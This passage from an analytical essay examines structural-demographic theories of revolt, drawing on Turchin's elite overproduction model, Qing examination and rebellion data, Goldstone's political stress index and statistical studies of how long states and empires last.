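If elites and commoners have the same rate of natural increase, the elite share of the population, e, changes by μ each year. Turchin uses μ0 = 0.002 and w0 = 1 for the nineteenth-century United States. With these values, a relative wage of 0.8 adds 0.05 percentage points a year to the elite share, so the share would double from 1 to 2 percent in 20 years. At a relative wage of 0.5, it would double in five years.

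Turchin assumes that elites divide everything the economy produces beyond wages. Average elite income, as a multiple of output per head, is then (1 − λw)/e, where λ is the share of the population that works, about one half. He measures elite competition by dividing the number of elites per government post by this average income. The table shows how the measure changes if government posts per head stay constant.

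| Relative wage | Elite share of population | Average elite income (multiple of output per head) | Elite competition (first row = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1% | 50 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 1% | 60 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 2% | 30 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 3% | 20 | 7.5 |

Low wages make elites richer at first, and competition among them eases. More people then join the elite to share the gains, and competition rises faster than elite numbers do, because each newcomer both reduces the average elite income and seeks a post.

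The Liminal Lens' *Democracy's Edge*, an essay series that draws on Turchin, claims that economic surplus inevitably creates a wealth pump. Turchin's equations do not imply this, because if wages keep pace with output, μ stays at zero or below and the elite share does not grow, however rich the society becomes.

### Why losing candidates are dangerous

In Turchin's account, falling average incomes make elites more competitive and less willing to cooperate. They spend more on display, which raises the income a family needs to pass as elite. A candidate for office can wait for the next vacancy when vacancies are common, but when they are rare, he may do better by joining others to drive out the people in office, who then have reason to form a faction of their own.

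Researchers understand this last step poorly. *Circulation of Elites in an Adaptive Network Model* (2025) points out that most models of recurring instability use society-wide totals, so the role of individual interactions remains largely unclear. The study instead models individual members of the elite, each with a political orientation and links that represent units of power. It assumes that people who already have power find it easier to gain more.

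Failed aspirants can do more damage than other discontented people because they often have the education, money and contacts to organize. Hungry villagers usually have none of these. Mounk's *There Is No Surplus Elite in America* quotes the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who wrote in 1968 that alienated university graduates prepare revolutions, secondary-school graduates plan coups, and people who left after primary school take part in more frequent but less serious unrest.

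### The Qing examinations

The Qing civil service offers unusually good evidence because the government recorded both candidates and degrees. A man began with the licentiate's degree, then took a provincial examination, a metropolitan examination in the capital and finally a palace examination. Those who passed the last became *jinshi*, the highest rank of scholar. Orlandi and colleagues give these figures for the metropolitan examination:

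| Year | Pass rate | Degrees awarded | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1691 | 6.2% | 154 | 2,500 |
| 1737 | 6.4% | 321 | 5,000 |
| 1742 | 5.2% | 310 | 5,993 |
| 1850 | 3.5% | 209 | 6,000 |
| 1890 | 5.5% | 328 | 6,000 |

The pass rate in 1850, on the eve of the Taiping rebellion, was little more than half the rate in 1691. But almost all the growth in the number of candidates came before 1742. Over the next century that number hardly changed, while China's population roughly doubled. The pass rate fell in that period because the government awarded a third fewer degrees. Each year in the table represents a single session, and the number of degrees awarded varied widely between sessions. It reached a low of 81 in 1796 and had recovered considerably by 1850.

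Men had to pass the provincial examination before they could take the metropolitan one, so provincial quotas limited the number of metropolitan candidates. That number could stay flat even as more men sought degrees. Competition did increase at the provincial level. In Beijing's provincial examination, 6,000 candidates competed for 276 degrees in 1654, a pass rate of 4.6 percent. The rate fell to 2.3 percent in 1748, when there were 10,000 candidates, and to 1.8 percent in 1874, when there were 13,000. In Shandong and Sichuan, the number of candidates tripled between the mid-eighteenth and late nineteenth centuries, while the number of degrees did not increase.

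Passing did not guarantee a job either. The number of provinces and counties stayed the same, so the number of posts did too, and qualified men without a post, known as expectant officials, became much more common. A growing number of officials had also bought their degrees. The last two columns below are calculated from the published percentages and rounded to the nearest ten.

| Year | Officials | Qualified by examination | Qualified by purchase | Number by examination | Number by purchase |
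|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1764 | 2,071 | 73.0% | 22.4% | 1,510 | 460 |
| 1840 | 1,949 | 65.7% | 29.3% | 1,280 | 570 |
| 1871 | 1,790 | 43.8% | 51.2% | 780 | 920 |
| 1895 | 1,975 | 47.9% | 49.4% | 950 | 980 |

Between 1764 and 1871 the number of officials who had qualified by examination fell by almost half. This hurt scholars without money more than the lower pass rate did. However, most of the change came after 1840, and the government sold degrees partly to pay for suppressing rebellions. The purchases are therefore better evidence that revolt increased competition than that competition caused the Taiping revolt.

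The sale of degrees before the rebellion is stronger evidence. From 1820 to 1850 the government sold more than 315,000 degrees, or about 160 for every official in the 1840 count. Some buyers may have wanted only the title, but those who hoped for office had paid for a claim that the state could not honor. A government short of money was therefore creating more aspirants by selling degrees.

Many of the men left over collected taxes on commission, which was illegal but widespread, or became "pettifoggers", who helped people with lawsuits without any legal standing to do so. Han Chinese candidates also resented the quotas and easier examinations reserved for Manchus and Mongols, which they would have considered unfair even if posts had been plentiful. Before the Taiping rebellion, Manchus made up 35.9 percent of governors-general and 26.5 percent of provincial governors.

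Almost all the highest-ranking Taiping leaders had failed the examinations several times. Hong Xiuquan, who led the movement, failed four times, and his cousin Hong Rengan five times. Orlandi and colleagues argue that years of study gave such men the skills to organize an uprising. This is plausible, but more than nine in ten candidates failed at each sitting for which figures survive. Nearly every educated man in China had failed an examination, so a rebellion with literate leaders would have had failed candidates among them in any century.

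Reduced quotas, bribery and scandals had already set off major examination riots in 1657, 1711, 1723, 1741 and 1750. The last four happened during the long internal peace of the Qing, so angry candidates alone were not enough to endanger the dynasty.

Orlandi and colleagues had no reliable yearly counts of elites or candidates, so they measured elite competition by dividing the population by the number of *jinshi* degrees awarded, assuming that the number of potential candidates grows with the population. They measured popular immiseration in a similar way, dividing the population by farmland. Farmland changed little, so population growth raises both measures, and the two are not independent evidence of strain.

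### English gentry and American manufacturers

England before its civil war is the main European example. Lawrence Stone, on whose work Goldstone drew, estimated that between 1540 and 1640 the number of English peers rose from about 60 to 160, and the number of gentry with the right to a coat of arms from perhaps 5,000 to 15,000. The population did not quite double. As in China, the state added to the problem by selling rank. James I sold titles to raise money. These are counts of people who had gained status, so they show that the elite grew faster than the population, but not how many people sought an office and failed to get one.

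Turchin's study of the United States before the Civil War has the opposite weakness, because it estimates elite competition without counting members of the elite. In the four northeastern states he modeled, migrants moved to the cities as farmland filled up, and from about 1820 wages fell behind economic growth. Successful artisans became manufacturers. In the model, the elite made up 1 percent of the urban population at the start, 2 percent by 1860 and 3 percent by 1870. His measure of elite competition rose extremely fast in the 1850s, even though the number of federal employees per head had doubled since the start of the period.

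The model's timing fits the Civil War, but Mounk objects that it does not fit Turchin's own record of unrest in those states, where riots and similar events peaked between about 1825 and 1835 and then declined rapidly. This is a serious problem for a model of the Northeast. Turchin could answer that the war matters more than any number of riots, but then the model would have several adjustable constants and only one event to explain.

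### Does the United States have a surplus elite today?

In *Age of Discord II*, Turchin traces elite competition in the United States from 1780 to 2010 with three indicators: the largest private fortunes relative to the median income, the price of an elite education relative to the median income, and political polarization in Congress. He finds that their shared trend is almost the inverse of the trend in popular well-being, which he considers notable because the two trends come from separate data.

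Two of the three indicators divide by median income, so they are not fully independent. Both rise when ordinary incomes stagnate, even if nothing changes among the rich or at the universities, and popular well-being would worsen at the same time. None of the indicators counts elite aspirants or the posts open to them. Such counts are hard to find. Stachowiak and Pasek (2025), who work with Turchin's stress index, note that data on elite numbers cover only a few recent years and depend on a disputed definition.

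The best-known criticism is also about the definition. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama complained that Turchin finds overproduction in so many eras because he defines the elite sometimes as the top 1 percent by income, sometimes as the top 10 percent and sometimes as every professional with a degree. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Turchin gave lawyers and millionaires as examples of American aspirants. Mounk therefore divides the theory into two claims and rejects both.

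The broad claim is that too many Americans expect to be well off. Mounk replies that most graduates are well off. Median household income is $117,600 for Americans with a bachelor's degree and $172,100 for those with a professional degree, against $80,610 for all households. He contrasts this with South Korea, where law schools in 1960 produced about eighteen times as many graduates as the profession could absorb. The narrow claim is that too many people want the few positions of real prestige, such as professorships. Mounk agrees, but argues that this was always true and that those who fail can find good jobs elsewhere. The gap between new history doctorates and academic jobs was about as bad in the 1970s as it is now. The historian Mintz (2026), in *Elite Overproduction and the Future of the Humanities*, likewise calls the postwar boom in academic hiring the exception. He thinks the number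 of educated people has mattered less than whether institutions had room for them.

Mounk also points out that the leaders of the Trump movement have little in common with unemployed academics, and that most of its new voters are working class. This objection is weaker because Turchin expects counter-elites to lead people who are not aspirants themselves, as failed scholars led Chinese peasants. Lawyers and millionaires also fit his definition better than academics do.

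*42% of America's recent college grads are working jobs that don't need a degree* (Lichtenberg 2026) cites Federal Reserve Bank of New York data for June 2026. About 42 percent of recent graduates were underemployed, meaning they worked in jobs that do not usually require a degree, and 5.7 percent were unemployed, compared with 4.1 percent of all workers. From 1990 to 2018, recent graduates had a higher unemployment rate than all workers in only eight months, but since January 2021 their rate has been higher every month. In 2025, Turchin told the same magazine that high unemployment among new graduates was evidence of an overproduction of degrees.

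Wildavsky (2026), in *The Misplaced Panic Over “Underemployed” College Graduates*, disputes more alarming figures from the Strada Education Foundation and the Burning Glass Institute, whose study put underemployment at 52 percent for new graduates and 45 percent ten years later. The study left out everyone who went on to a graduate or professional degree, about 38 percent of all graduates and a group that includes doctors and lawyers. If all of them found suitable work, the ten-year figure for all graduates would be about 28 percent. Wildavsky adds that workers aged 22 to 27 without degrees had an unemployment rate of 7.2 percent, so a degree still helps, although the advantage is close to its smallest on record.

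The unemployment figures support Turchin better than the underemployment figures do. Recent graduates have always been young and inexperienced, so age cannot explain why their position relative to other workers has worsened. But underemployment is no more common than it was three decades ago, according to a New York Fed analysis that Mounk cites. Mounk's argument does not account for growth in the number of graduates. If the share of young people who graduate doubles and 42 percent of graduates remain underemployed, the number of underemployed graduates per thousand young people also doubles. The additional graduates may never have expected to join an elite, however.

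French commentators took up the same question in the autumn of 2026, during a wave of youth protest. *Work on Elite Dynamics and Inequality*, a list on Turchin's website, summarizes an October article in *Le Monde* by Pascal Riché that set out sociologists' objections. In the article, Turchin opposed restricting access to universities. His position is consistent with his equations, in which low relative wages enlarge the elite and education does not appear. Closing universities would therefore leave the wealth pump running, and the number of graduates, which dominates the public debate, is only an indirect sign of the process he describes.

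### Telling overproduction from ordinary competition

Desirable posts always attract more applicants than there are places, so a low success rate is weak evidence of elite overproduction. More than 95 percent of candidates failed Beijing's provincial examination in 1654, early in the Qing dynasty, which lasted another two and a half centuries. A useful measure would count the people who tried for a fixed list of posts, chosen before anyone looks at the record of unrest. Overproduction would then mean that the number of candidates per post had risen well above its level in earlier peaceful periods.

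The measure should also include what happens to failed candidates. One who finds a respected and well-paid job has much less reason to rebel than one who must live by illegal tax collecting. The Qing and the United States both had far more ambitious people than high offices, but those who missed out fared very differently, and Mounk's income figures are most persuasive on this point. India is closer to the Qing. According to The New Indian Express' *Higher education booms but joblessness worsens*, which reports on a study by Azim Premji University, the number of Indian graduates roughly tripled between 2004 and 2023, and nearly 40 percent of graduates aged 15 to 25 are jobless, a far higher share than among less educated people.

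Even a sharp rise on both counts would show only that aspirants had a motive to revolt. To connect aspirants to instability, researchers would have to show that failed candidates joined revolts more often than equally educated people who succeeded or never competed. The difference should be largest where the odds had worsened most. In Qing China, for instance, Shandong and Sichuan should have produced unusually many rebel leaders for their size. The Taiping movement began in Guangxi, so the figures for Beijing, Shandong and Sichuan cannot show whether worsening odds drove its founders to revolt.

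## How the strains combine into revolt

Poverty, frustrated ambition and an empty treasury can each trouble a state for decades without bringing it down. Structural-demographic theory attributes large revolts to all three growing together. Hungry villagers have few capable leaders until failed candidates for office join them, and a bankrupt government can neither feed the villagers nor pay soldiers to defeat them.

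### The political stress index

Goldstone expressed this idea as a formula, and later studies have kept it:

PSI = MMP × EMP × SFD

PSI is the political stress index. Mass mobilization potential (MMP) is the readiness of ordinary people to join a revolt. It rises when living standards fall and when many people are in their twenties or live in towns, where, as Turchin notes, they can act together more easily. Elite mobilization potential (EMP) is the intensity of competition among elites and aspirants. State fiscal distress (SFD) is the gap between what the state takes in and what it has to spend, and some versions also include the public's loss of trust in the government.

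The table compares multiplying the three factors with simply adding them. The numbers are invented, and 1 is the level in calm times.

| Situation | MMP | EMP | SFD | Sum | Product (PSI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One strain doubles | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Two strains double | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| All three double | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Severe poverty and competition, full treasury | 4 | 4 | 0.05 | 8.05 | 0.8 |

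When all three strains double, their sum doubles but their product rises eightfold. Whether the strains are added or multiplied matters much less for small changes. If each strain rises by 10 percent, the product rises by 33 percent, close to the 30 percent that comes from adding the three increases.

In the last row, poverty and competition are each four times their normal level, yet the index is lower than in calm times because the state has plenty of money. If an expensive war then raised fiscal distress from 0.05 to 0.5, the index would jump from 0.8 to 8. Anyone who followed only the index would have had no warning, so the three factors also need to be watched separately.

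Multiplying the three strains also implies that two severe ones are harmless when the third is absent. This is reasonable for a mass revolt, which needs followers, leaders and a weak opponent, but less so for a palace coup, which ambitious generals can stage even when peasants are well fed.

### Pressures and triggers

Goldstone compared revolutions to earthquakes, in which strain builds slowly along a fault until a sudden slip releases it. Structural-demographic theorists similarly distinguish pressures, which grow over years or decades and are fairly predictable, from triggers, which set off the violence and are hard to foresee. The three factors of the index are pressures, while a drought, a lost war or the arrest of a popular leader can be a trigger.

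Historians can easily overrate the triggers of revolt because disasters were so common. According to *Climate and China's Dynastic Cycles*, Chinese histories record notable famines in 826 of the 2,117 years of dynastic rule, or about two years in every five. If those years had been scattered at random, any three-year period would have had a 77 percent chance of including at least one famine year. Most revolts would therefore have followed a recent famine even if famine played no part in causing them.

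Stable states suffered the same shocks and survived. China had a major drought in the 1720s, when the Qing were strong, and no great rebellion followed. The Qing also gained territory from the many foreign wars they fought in their first century and a half. By contrast, a famine in the northwest in 1630–31 helped bring down the Ming, who were already weak.

Pressures can also make triggers more likely. Disease spreads faster among people who are badly fed, crowded together or on the move. Weather causes drought, but whether a drought leads to famine depends on how much grain people have stored and whether the state can deliver relief. Famine is therefore partly a result of the pressures it seems to trigger.

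Distinguishing triggers from underlying pressure can make the theory impossible to test. A theorist can call a drought a trigger if a revolt follows it, or say the pressure was too low if none does. To avoid this, researchers have to measure the pressure independently of the revolts.

### The Taiping rebellion

The Taiping rebellion of 1850–64 is the theory's most important Chinese example. More than 20 million people died, and Orlandi and colleagues call it the bloodiest civil war on record. Its leader, Hong Xiuquan, fell ill after one of his examination failures and had visions. He later read Christian tracts and concluded that he was the younger brother of Jesus, sent to rid China of demons. He came to count the Manchus among them. His followers in the southern province of Guangxi were mostly poor, and many, like Hong, were Hakka, a Chinese minority. Peasants, miners and charcoal burners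 made up much of the army. In 1853 the rebels captured Nanjing and held it as their capital for eleven years.

All three strains were present by then, and so were possible triggers. Britain had easily defeated the Qing in 1842, and a major famine struck in 1846–49. Orlandi and colleagues also mention a famine dated 1850–73 as a contributing cause, but it began in the same year as the rebellion, and the fighting may have partly caused it.

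The Qing survived largely because many elites stayed loyal. Zeng Guofan, who organized the army that retook Nanjing in 1864, had passed the palace examination, a level Hong never came close to reaching. He and other scholars raised troops in their home provinces when the regular forces failed. Leaders on both sides had taken the examinations, and the men who had gained most from the system had good reason to defend it.

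Other revolts overlapped with this one. The Nian rebellion lasted from 1851 to 1868, and the Dungan revolts began in 1862. The Dungan revolts reduced the population by about 21 million, and Gansu and northern Xinjiang lost around three-quarters of their people. The deaths left more land for each survivor, and new government posts eased competition among the elite. But the new provincial commanders kept much of the remaining surplus, and their rivalries later contributed to the rise of warlords.

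### Testing the index on the Qing

Orlandi and colleagues calculated the index for each decade from 1640 to 1910, which gave 28 values. They compared it with a record of internal war, then tested drought, famine and foreign war as rival explanations in the same way.

| Quantity | Measure |
|---|---|
| Mass mobilization potential | Population divided by arable land |
| Elite mobilization potential | Population divided by the number of *jinshi*, the highest degree, awarded each year |
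| State fiscal distress | Spending minus revenue, divided by revenue |
| Internal war | Years of rebellion or civil war per decade, from a list of 57 conflicts |
| Foreign war | Years of war with foreign states per decade, from a list of 55 conflicts |
| Drought and famine | Number of places that reported each disaster |

A rebellion that lasted from 1850 to 1852 added three years to Orlandi and colleagues' record of internal war, and they counted simultaneous rebellions separately. A year of the Taiping war therefore counts the same as a year of a small local uprising. They admit that the measure is crude, but death tolls for many of the conflicts are unreliable or missing, and larger wars tend to last longer.

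Mass and elite mobilization potential rose throughout the eighteenth century and peaked early in the nineteenth. Fiscal distress began to rise only around 1800 and peaked later. The full index was highest between 1840 and 1850, just before the Taiping rebellion, and never returned to its early level.

The index alone accounted for about half of the variation in internal war between decades. If the two were unrelated and the decades were independent, a match this close would occur about twice in 100,000 tries. No single factor or pair of factors matched the record as well as the full product. When the researchers added drought, famine and foreign war, only the index had a statistically significant relationship with internal war.

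They also tried to predict each decade's wars from conditions in the previous decade, and the index was again the best predictor. The earlier level of internal war also helped, perhaps because wars often lasted into the next decade, but the other three variables did not. Orlandi and colleagues concluded that neither natural disasters nor foreign attacks could have destroyed the dynasty on their own, although both set off crises once internal strain was high.

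### How much the Qing test proves

The test is weaker than the statistics suggest because the 28 decades are not independent. Both the index and internal war were mostly low in the first half of the period and high in the second. Opium imports and many other things followed the same course, so they would also correlate with internal war. The researchers had to fill gaps in their data with smooth curves, which makes neighboring decades even more alike.

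The first two measures both include population, so multiplying them gives population squared, divided by farmland and by degrees. Population growth between 1700 and 1850 would have raised this part of the index about tenfold even if farmland and degrees had stayed the same. The index is therefore close to a measure of population squared times the budget deficit, and its match with internal war is little evidence about elite competition in particular.

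The index includes the budget deficit, which the Taiping war increased in the 1850s. Because the war continued into the 1860s, using the index for one decade to predict war in the next partly means using the war to predict its own continuation. Controlling for the earlier level of internal war reduces this problem but may not remove it. The rise of the index before 1850 is better evidence because the war had not yet begun.

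However, foreign war contributed to that early rise, since Orlandi and colleagues say that unsuccessful wars after 1830 did much to increase fiscal distress. Part of the damage done by foreign powers therefore counts as evidence for the internal explanation. The separate measure of foreign war counts years of fighting, but a short war that ended in defeat and a large indemnity could hurt the Qing more than a long frontier campaign.

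Zhou (2023), in *Unification and Division*, models how foreign threats can lead to revolt at home. A ruler who faces a stronger enemy raises taxes to pay for defense, which makes peasant revolt more likely. He also gives officials more freedom to act, which makes it easier for them to seize power. The Tang, for example, let frontier generals control the troops and finances of several regions, and An Lushan used these resources to rebel. If Zhou is right, foreign war causes internal strain, so the two should not be counted as rival explanations.

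The index may also fall when stress rises, because it is a product and fiscal distress is negative when the state has a surplus. If the surplus is 20 percent of revenue and the other two factors, poverty and elite competition, are both 1, the index is −0.2. If those two factors double, it falls to −0.8. The Qing ran surpluses for most of the period before 1840, so this could affect more than half of the values unless the researchers first shifted the scale.

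The test is also about revolt rather than the fall of the dynasty. The index peaked about sixty years before the 1911 revolution, and the Qing survived the worst of the rebellions. The final crisis began when the government tried to nationalize local railway projects and give foreign banks control of them. Protests in Sichuan and an uprising in Wuchang followed, and provinces then broke away. The strains of the 1840s may have left the dynasty too weak to survive this crisis, but a comparison of internal wars by decade can't show that.

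A single dynasty can't show how often high pressure ends in revolt. Orlandi and colleagues compare China with Russia, where the population grew from under 5 million in 1613 to more than 60 million in 1860, peasants became shorter, and defeat in the Crimean War discredited the government. Russia had peasant unrest and terrorism but no civil war on the scale of the Taiping Rebellion. They attribute this partly to the reforms of the 1860s, which suggests that governments can relieve the pressure. But it also makes the theory harder to test, since its supporters can cite reform whenever a revolt doesn't happen. A fairer test would use measures chosen in advance and apply them to many states, including those that stayed peaceful.

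### Climate as a cause

Other researchers think climate mattered more. Cool periods in China usually brought a weaker monsoon and worse droughts. Several studies have found that wars, revolts and changes of dynasty became more common when the climate was unfavorable. Zhou cites the economist Chen, who argued that natural disasters and climate change did more than population pressure to determine whether peasants rebelled.

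Zhao, Zhang and Xiao (2018) reached the opposite conclusion for the North China Plain under the Qing. According to Orlandi and colleagues, they found that climate shocks did not significantly raise the probability of revolt, and they mainly blamed interruptions in the silver supply. Hongjun Zhao, who co-wrote Orlandi and colleagues' study, appears to have led this one too, so the agreement between the two is not fully independent. The finding also covers only one region, far from where the Taiping movement began, and the lack of a significant effect doesn't prove that there was none. State granaries may have protected the region from droughts that would otherwise have caused unrest.

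Part of the disagreement may arise because "climate" covers two different things. A drought lasting a year or two can be a trigger, whereas a cold century acts as a pressure, because lower harvests reduce the number of people the land can support. Suppose a state runs a deficit once its population exceeds 75 percent of the carrying capacity, as in the earlier example of Turchin's model. If colder weather lowers the carrying capacity by a tenth, an unchanged population goes from 70 to 78 percent of capacity, and the state begins to lose money.

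The Qing test would largely miss this effect. Its measure of poverty is based on the area of farmland rather than its grain output, and a single dynasty includes few long swings in climate, whereas Chen's data cover North China from 25 to 1911. The test is more informative about droughts and famines, but it assumes that each has the same effect in every decade. The theory predicts that a drought should matter much more when pressure is high, so a proper test of triggers would compare similar droughts at different levels of the index. It would also need yearly data, since a ten-year total can't show whether a revolt began before or after a bad harvest.

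### Farmers, rulers and bandits

The index covers the conditions for revolt but not the decisions of the people who take part. Economists had already modeled some of these decisions. *Secular Cycles and Millennial Trends* (Korotayev 2016) traces mathematical modeling of these cycles to the 1980s, when the economist Dan Usher applied it to China.

*The Dynastic Cycle and the Stationary State* (Usher, 1989) divides society into farmers, rulers and bandits. Rulers tax the farmers and hunt the bandits out of self-interest. As the population grows, farmers become poorer and the surplus per ruler shrinks. Eventually the rulers may find that robbery pays better than governing and become bandits themselves, at which point despotism gives way to anarchy.

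This collapse isn't inevitable. If poverty stops population growth while the surplus can still support a ruling class, the society settles into a poor but stable despotism. Suppose rulers need each farmer to produce at least 1.2 tons of grain. If the population stops growing when output per farmer falls to 1.3 tons, the rulers survive, but if it keeps growing until output per farmer is 1.1 tons, the rulers turn to banditry before growth stops.

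In Usher's 1986 working paper of the same title, the risk of dying in combat strongly affects population growth. Anarchy can therefore reduce the population until farmers again produce enough to support rulers. The revolt ends because there are fewer people to feed, even if nobody has reformed the government.

The late Qing offers some support for Usher's idea that the powerful switch sides. Magistrates and military commanders who enriched themselves at the state's expense still held government posts, but in Usher's terms they were moving from rule toward banditry.

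In *Famine, Revolt, and the Dynastic Cycle* (1994), Chu and Lee tried to explain why falls in China's population so often coincided with changes of dynasty. They attributed most of the losses to internal wars, which famine or overcrowding had often started. Standard population models, which group people by age and let crowding slow growth, could not explain this pattern, so Chu and Lee grouped people by occupation as peasants, bandits or rulers. In their model, peasants become bandits when hunger makes farming a worse choice than robbery. War then kills so many people that the survivors have enough land, and farming becomes attractive again.

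Saeed and Pavlov (2006), in *Dynastic cycle*, wrote a rule for this choice. With their values, the number of bandits changes each year by

dB/dt = 0.01F/(iψ) − 0.1Biψ

In the model, when farmers and bandits earn the same and state control is at its normal level, a population of 100 farmers and 10 bandits is stable, because each year one farmer turns to banditry and one bandit returns to farming. If farmers' income relative to bandits' falls by half, two farmers leave and only half a bandit returns, so the number of bandits grows by 1.5 that year. If state control also falls by half, it grows by 3.75. Poverty and a weak state together have more than twice the effect of either one alone. The political stress index multiplies its components, which has a similar effect.

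Saeed and Pavlov also tested what happens when a state adds soldiers. At first banditry declines and more people farm. But the state can't raise enough tax to keep the larger army, so some soldiers go home, and the better harvests give the remaining bandits more to steal. Society ends up worse off, just as it does after an equal increase in farmers or bandits. The model has a fixed amount of land and no births or deaths, so the state can't escape by growing richer, and war can't relieve the pressure by killing people.

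The historian Ge, whose work Zhou cites, objects to explanations based on population, arguing that only some regions of China were overcrowded before the Ming. If so, these models fit the Qing better than the Han or Tang. They also leave out failed scholars like Hong. A peasant in these models becomes a bandit because robbery pays better, whereas the Taiping leaders built an army and a government to replace the Qing.

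### Why order can collapse suddenly

Pressures build over decades, but an empire can lose control within months. In *Inequality, unrest and the failure of states* (Lawson and Oak, 2018), this sudden loss occurs because each faction's decision depends on what the others do. Factions that cooperate pool their resources and receive shares according to their power, so the strong grow stronger. A faction that rebels takes a loss but escapes this unequal division and gains power. Each rebellion also shrinks the pool, which leaves the loyal factions worse off and more likely to rebel themselves.

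Small differences in factions' readiness to rebel can determine whether a revolt spreads. Suppose that the first of five factions will rebel on its own, the second once one other has rebelled, the third after two, the fourth after three and the fifth after four. Then all five will rebel. If the second faction instead waits for two others, only the first rebels. The overall level of discontent is almost the same in both cases, so an average such as the political stress index can't distinguish a failed local revolt from the collapse of a state.

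In this model, rebellion ends when power has spread evenly enough that factions benefit from cooperating again. Order then returns almost as quickly as it broke down, and the cycle repeats without any population growth or food shortage. Failed revolts do the most harm to weak factions that stayed loyal, which makes the next revolt more likely to succeed.

Lawson and Oak predict that a state is least stable when its leader is most powerful, because the other factions then have the least to lose. According to structural-demographic theory, the danger is greatest when the state is short of money. Qing history partly supports each view. The White Lotus rebellion began in 1794, when the empire was near its largest extent and still ran surpluses, but the far more destructive Taiping rebellion came after regular deficits had begun. Lawson and Oak support their prediction with examples of powerful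 rulers whose reigns ended in unrest, such as the Roman emperors Domitian and Commodus. They did not count the powerful rulers who died peacefully, so these examples are weak evidence.

*Regime change in a model for political opinion dynamics* (Jochim and Bornholdt, 2026) describes a model that produces repeated upheavals without an economy. People copy political ideas from their neighbors, popular ideas spread more easily, and nobody returns to an idea they have given up. New ideas appear slowly and reduce support for the dominant one, until one of them spreads rapidly and replaces it.

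The researchers compared this pattern with a list of China's internal wars from 221 BCE to 1929, counted in five-year periods. Periods with many wars tended to follow one another, with a correlation of 0.65 between neighboring periods, or about 0.55 after the researchers removed trends longer than a century. Around the largest peaks, the number of wars rose faster and faster and then fell at a roughly steady rate, as in the model. The American record showed similar clustering but a different pattern of decline, and clustering was weak or absent in the European records. The Chinese list also includes wars between rival states when the country was divided, so not every peak represents a revolt against a central government.

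One would also expect this clustering if one revolt encourages the next, by showing that the government is weak or by leaving armed men without work. Slow pressure would then be needed to start a wave of violence, but not to explain its full size. In the model, the population divides into more and more groups with different ideas before each upheaval, while the future winner is still small. Jochim and Bornholdt measure this warning sign by squaring each group's share of the population, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total. One group with 90 percent of the population and ten with 1 percent each give a value of 1.2, compared with 3.3 for one group with half the population and five with a tenth each. The measure requires data on what people believe rather than how poor they are, and Jochim and Bornholdt tried it only inside the model.

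## Whether empires fall on a regular schedule

If states decay from within, as the dynastic and secular cycle theories both hold, old states should be more fragile than young ones, and in a strict cycle they should all fall at about the same age. Researchers can test this using only the dates when states began and ended, which avoids disputed estimates of population, elite numbers and state finances, though the dates have problems too.

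### Hazard and what each theory predicts

The hazard is the chance that a state ends in a given year, if it has lasted until then. Demographers call the same quantity the force of mortality when they study human lifespans, according to *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021). The formula is

h(t) = f(t)/S(t)

Here S(t) is the share of states that reach age t, and f(t) is the yearly rate at which states end at that age, as a share of all states that formed. If 100 states form, 40 of them reach age 150, and one of those 40 ends within the next year, then f(150) is 1 in 100 and the hazard at age 150 is 1 in 40.

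If states fall only by chance, their hazard, or risk of falling in a given year, stays constant, but if they weaken with age, it rises. In a strict cycle, the hazard stays near zero for most of the cycle and then jumps, so most states last about the same length of time. The table uses invented numbers to show how each pattern affects a state's chance of lasting another 50 years.

| Pattern | Assumed hazard | New state | State aged 200 |
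|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1 in 200 every year | 78% | 78% |
| Ageing | Rises steadily from 0.2% to 0.6% a year over two centuries, then stays there | 88% | 74% |
| Strict cycle | Every state ends between the ages of 220 and 280 | 100% | 50% |

The first row is the yearly survival chance, 0.995, raised to the 50th power. The old state has survived two centuries, but its risk of falling is the same as the new state's.

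An average lifespan can't show whether states fall on a regular schedule. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) treats an average of about two centuries as a "clock speed" for governments. But if every state had a constant 1 in 200 chance of ending each year, the average would also be about 200 years, while 22 percent of states would end within their first 50 years and another 22 percent would last more than 300.

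The spread of lifespans is more informative. With a constant hazard, the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) equals the average. In the strict cycle above, the standard deviation would be only about 17 years, against an average of 250.

### What the lifespans show

*The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) analyzed about 40 empires between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. They lasted about 220 years on average, and their lifespans fit a model in which the risk of collapse does not depend on an empire's age.

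Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the last five thousand years. The mean lifespan (298 years) and the standard deviation (310 years) were nearly equal, as a constant hazard predicts. The median lifespan was 210 years, compared with a predicted 207. A test found no significant departure from a constant hazard, although Ciliberti notes that this doesn't prove the hazard was constant.

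Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, found instead that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after it formed and then leveled off. In BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), co-author Luke Kemp explains that they used both their own list of 324 states from 2000 BCE to 1800 CE, called MOROS, and a set of 291 from the Seshat databank, which archaeologists and historians maintain. Both datasets showed the same pattern, and it remained when the researchers left out dynasties, which often end because of succession disputes.

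Sample size may explain part of this disagreement. Under both the ageing hazard in the table and a constant hazard of 0.4 percent a year, 45 percent of states reach age 200. But 74 percent of the ageing states reach age 100, against 67 percent of those with a constant hazard. Among 41 empires, this is a difference of only three, which could easily be luck. Among 168 it is about 12, which Ciliberti's test could still miss. Among 324 it is about 23, enough for a sensitive test to detect. The studies of empires therefore don't rule out the moderate ageing that Scheffer and colleagues report.

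States may keep ageing after two centuries even though the measured hazard levels off, because the loss of fragile states lowers the average. Suppose half of all states have a constant yearly hazard of 1 in 100 and the other half 1 in 400. The average hazard begins at about 0.63 percent. After 200 years most of the fragile states have gone, and the average among the survivors is about 0.39 percent, although no individual state has become safer. This effect also makes the rise in the first two centuries more impressive, because the early loss of fragile states should have pushed the measured hazard down.

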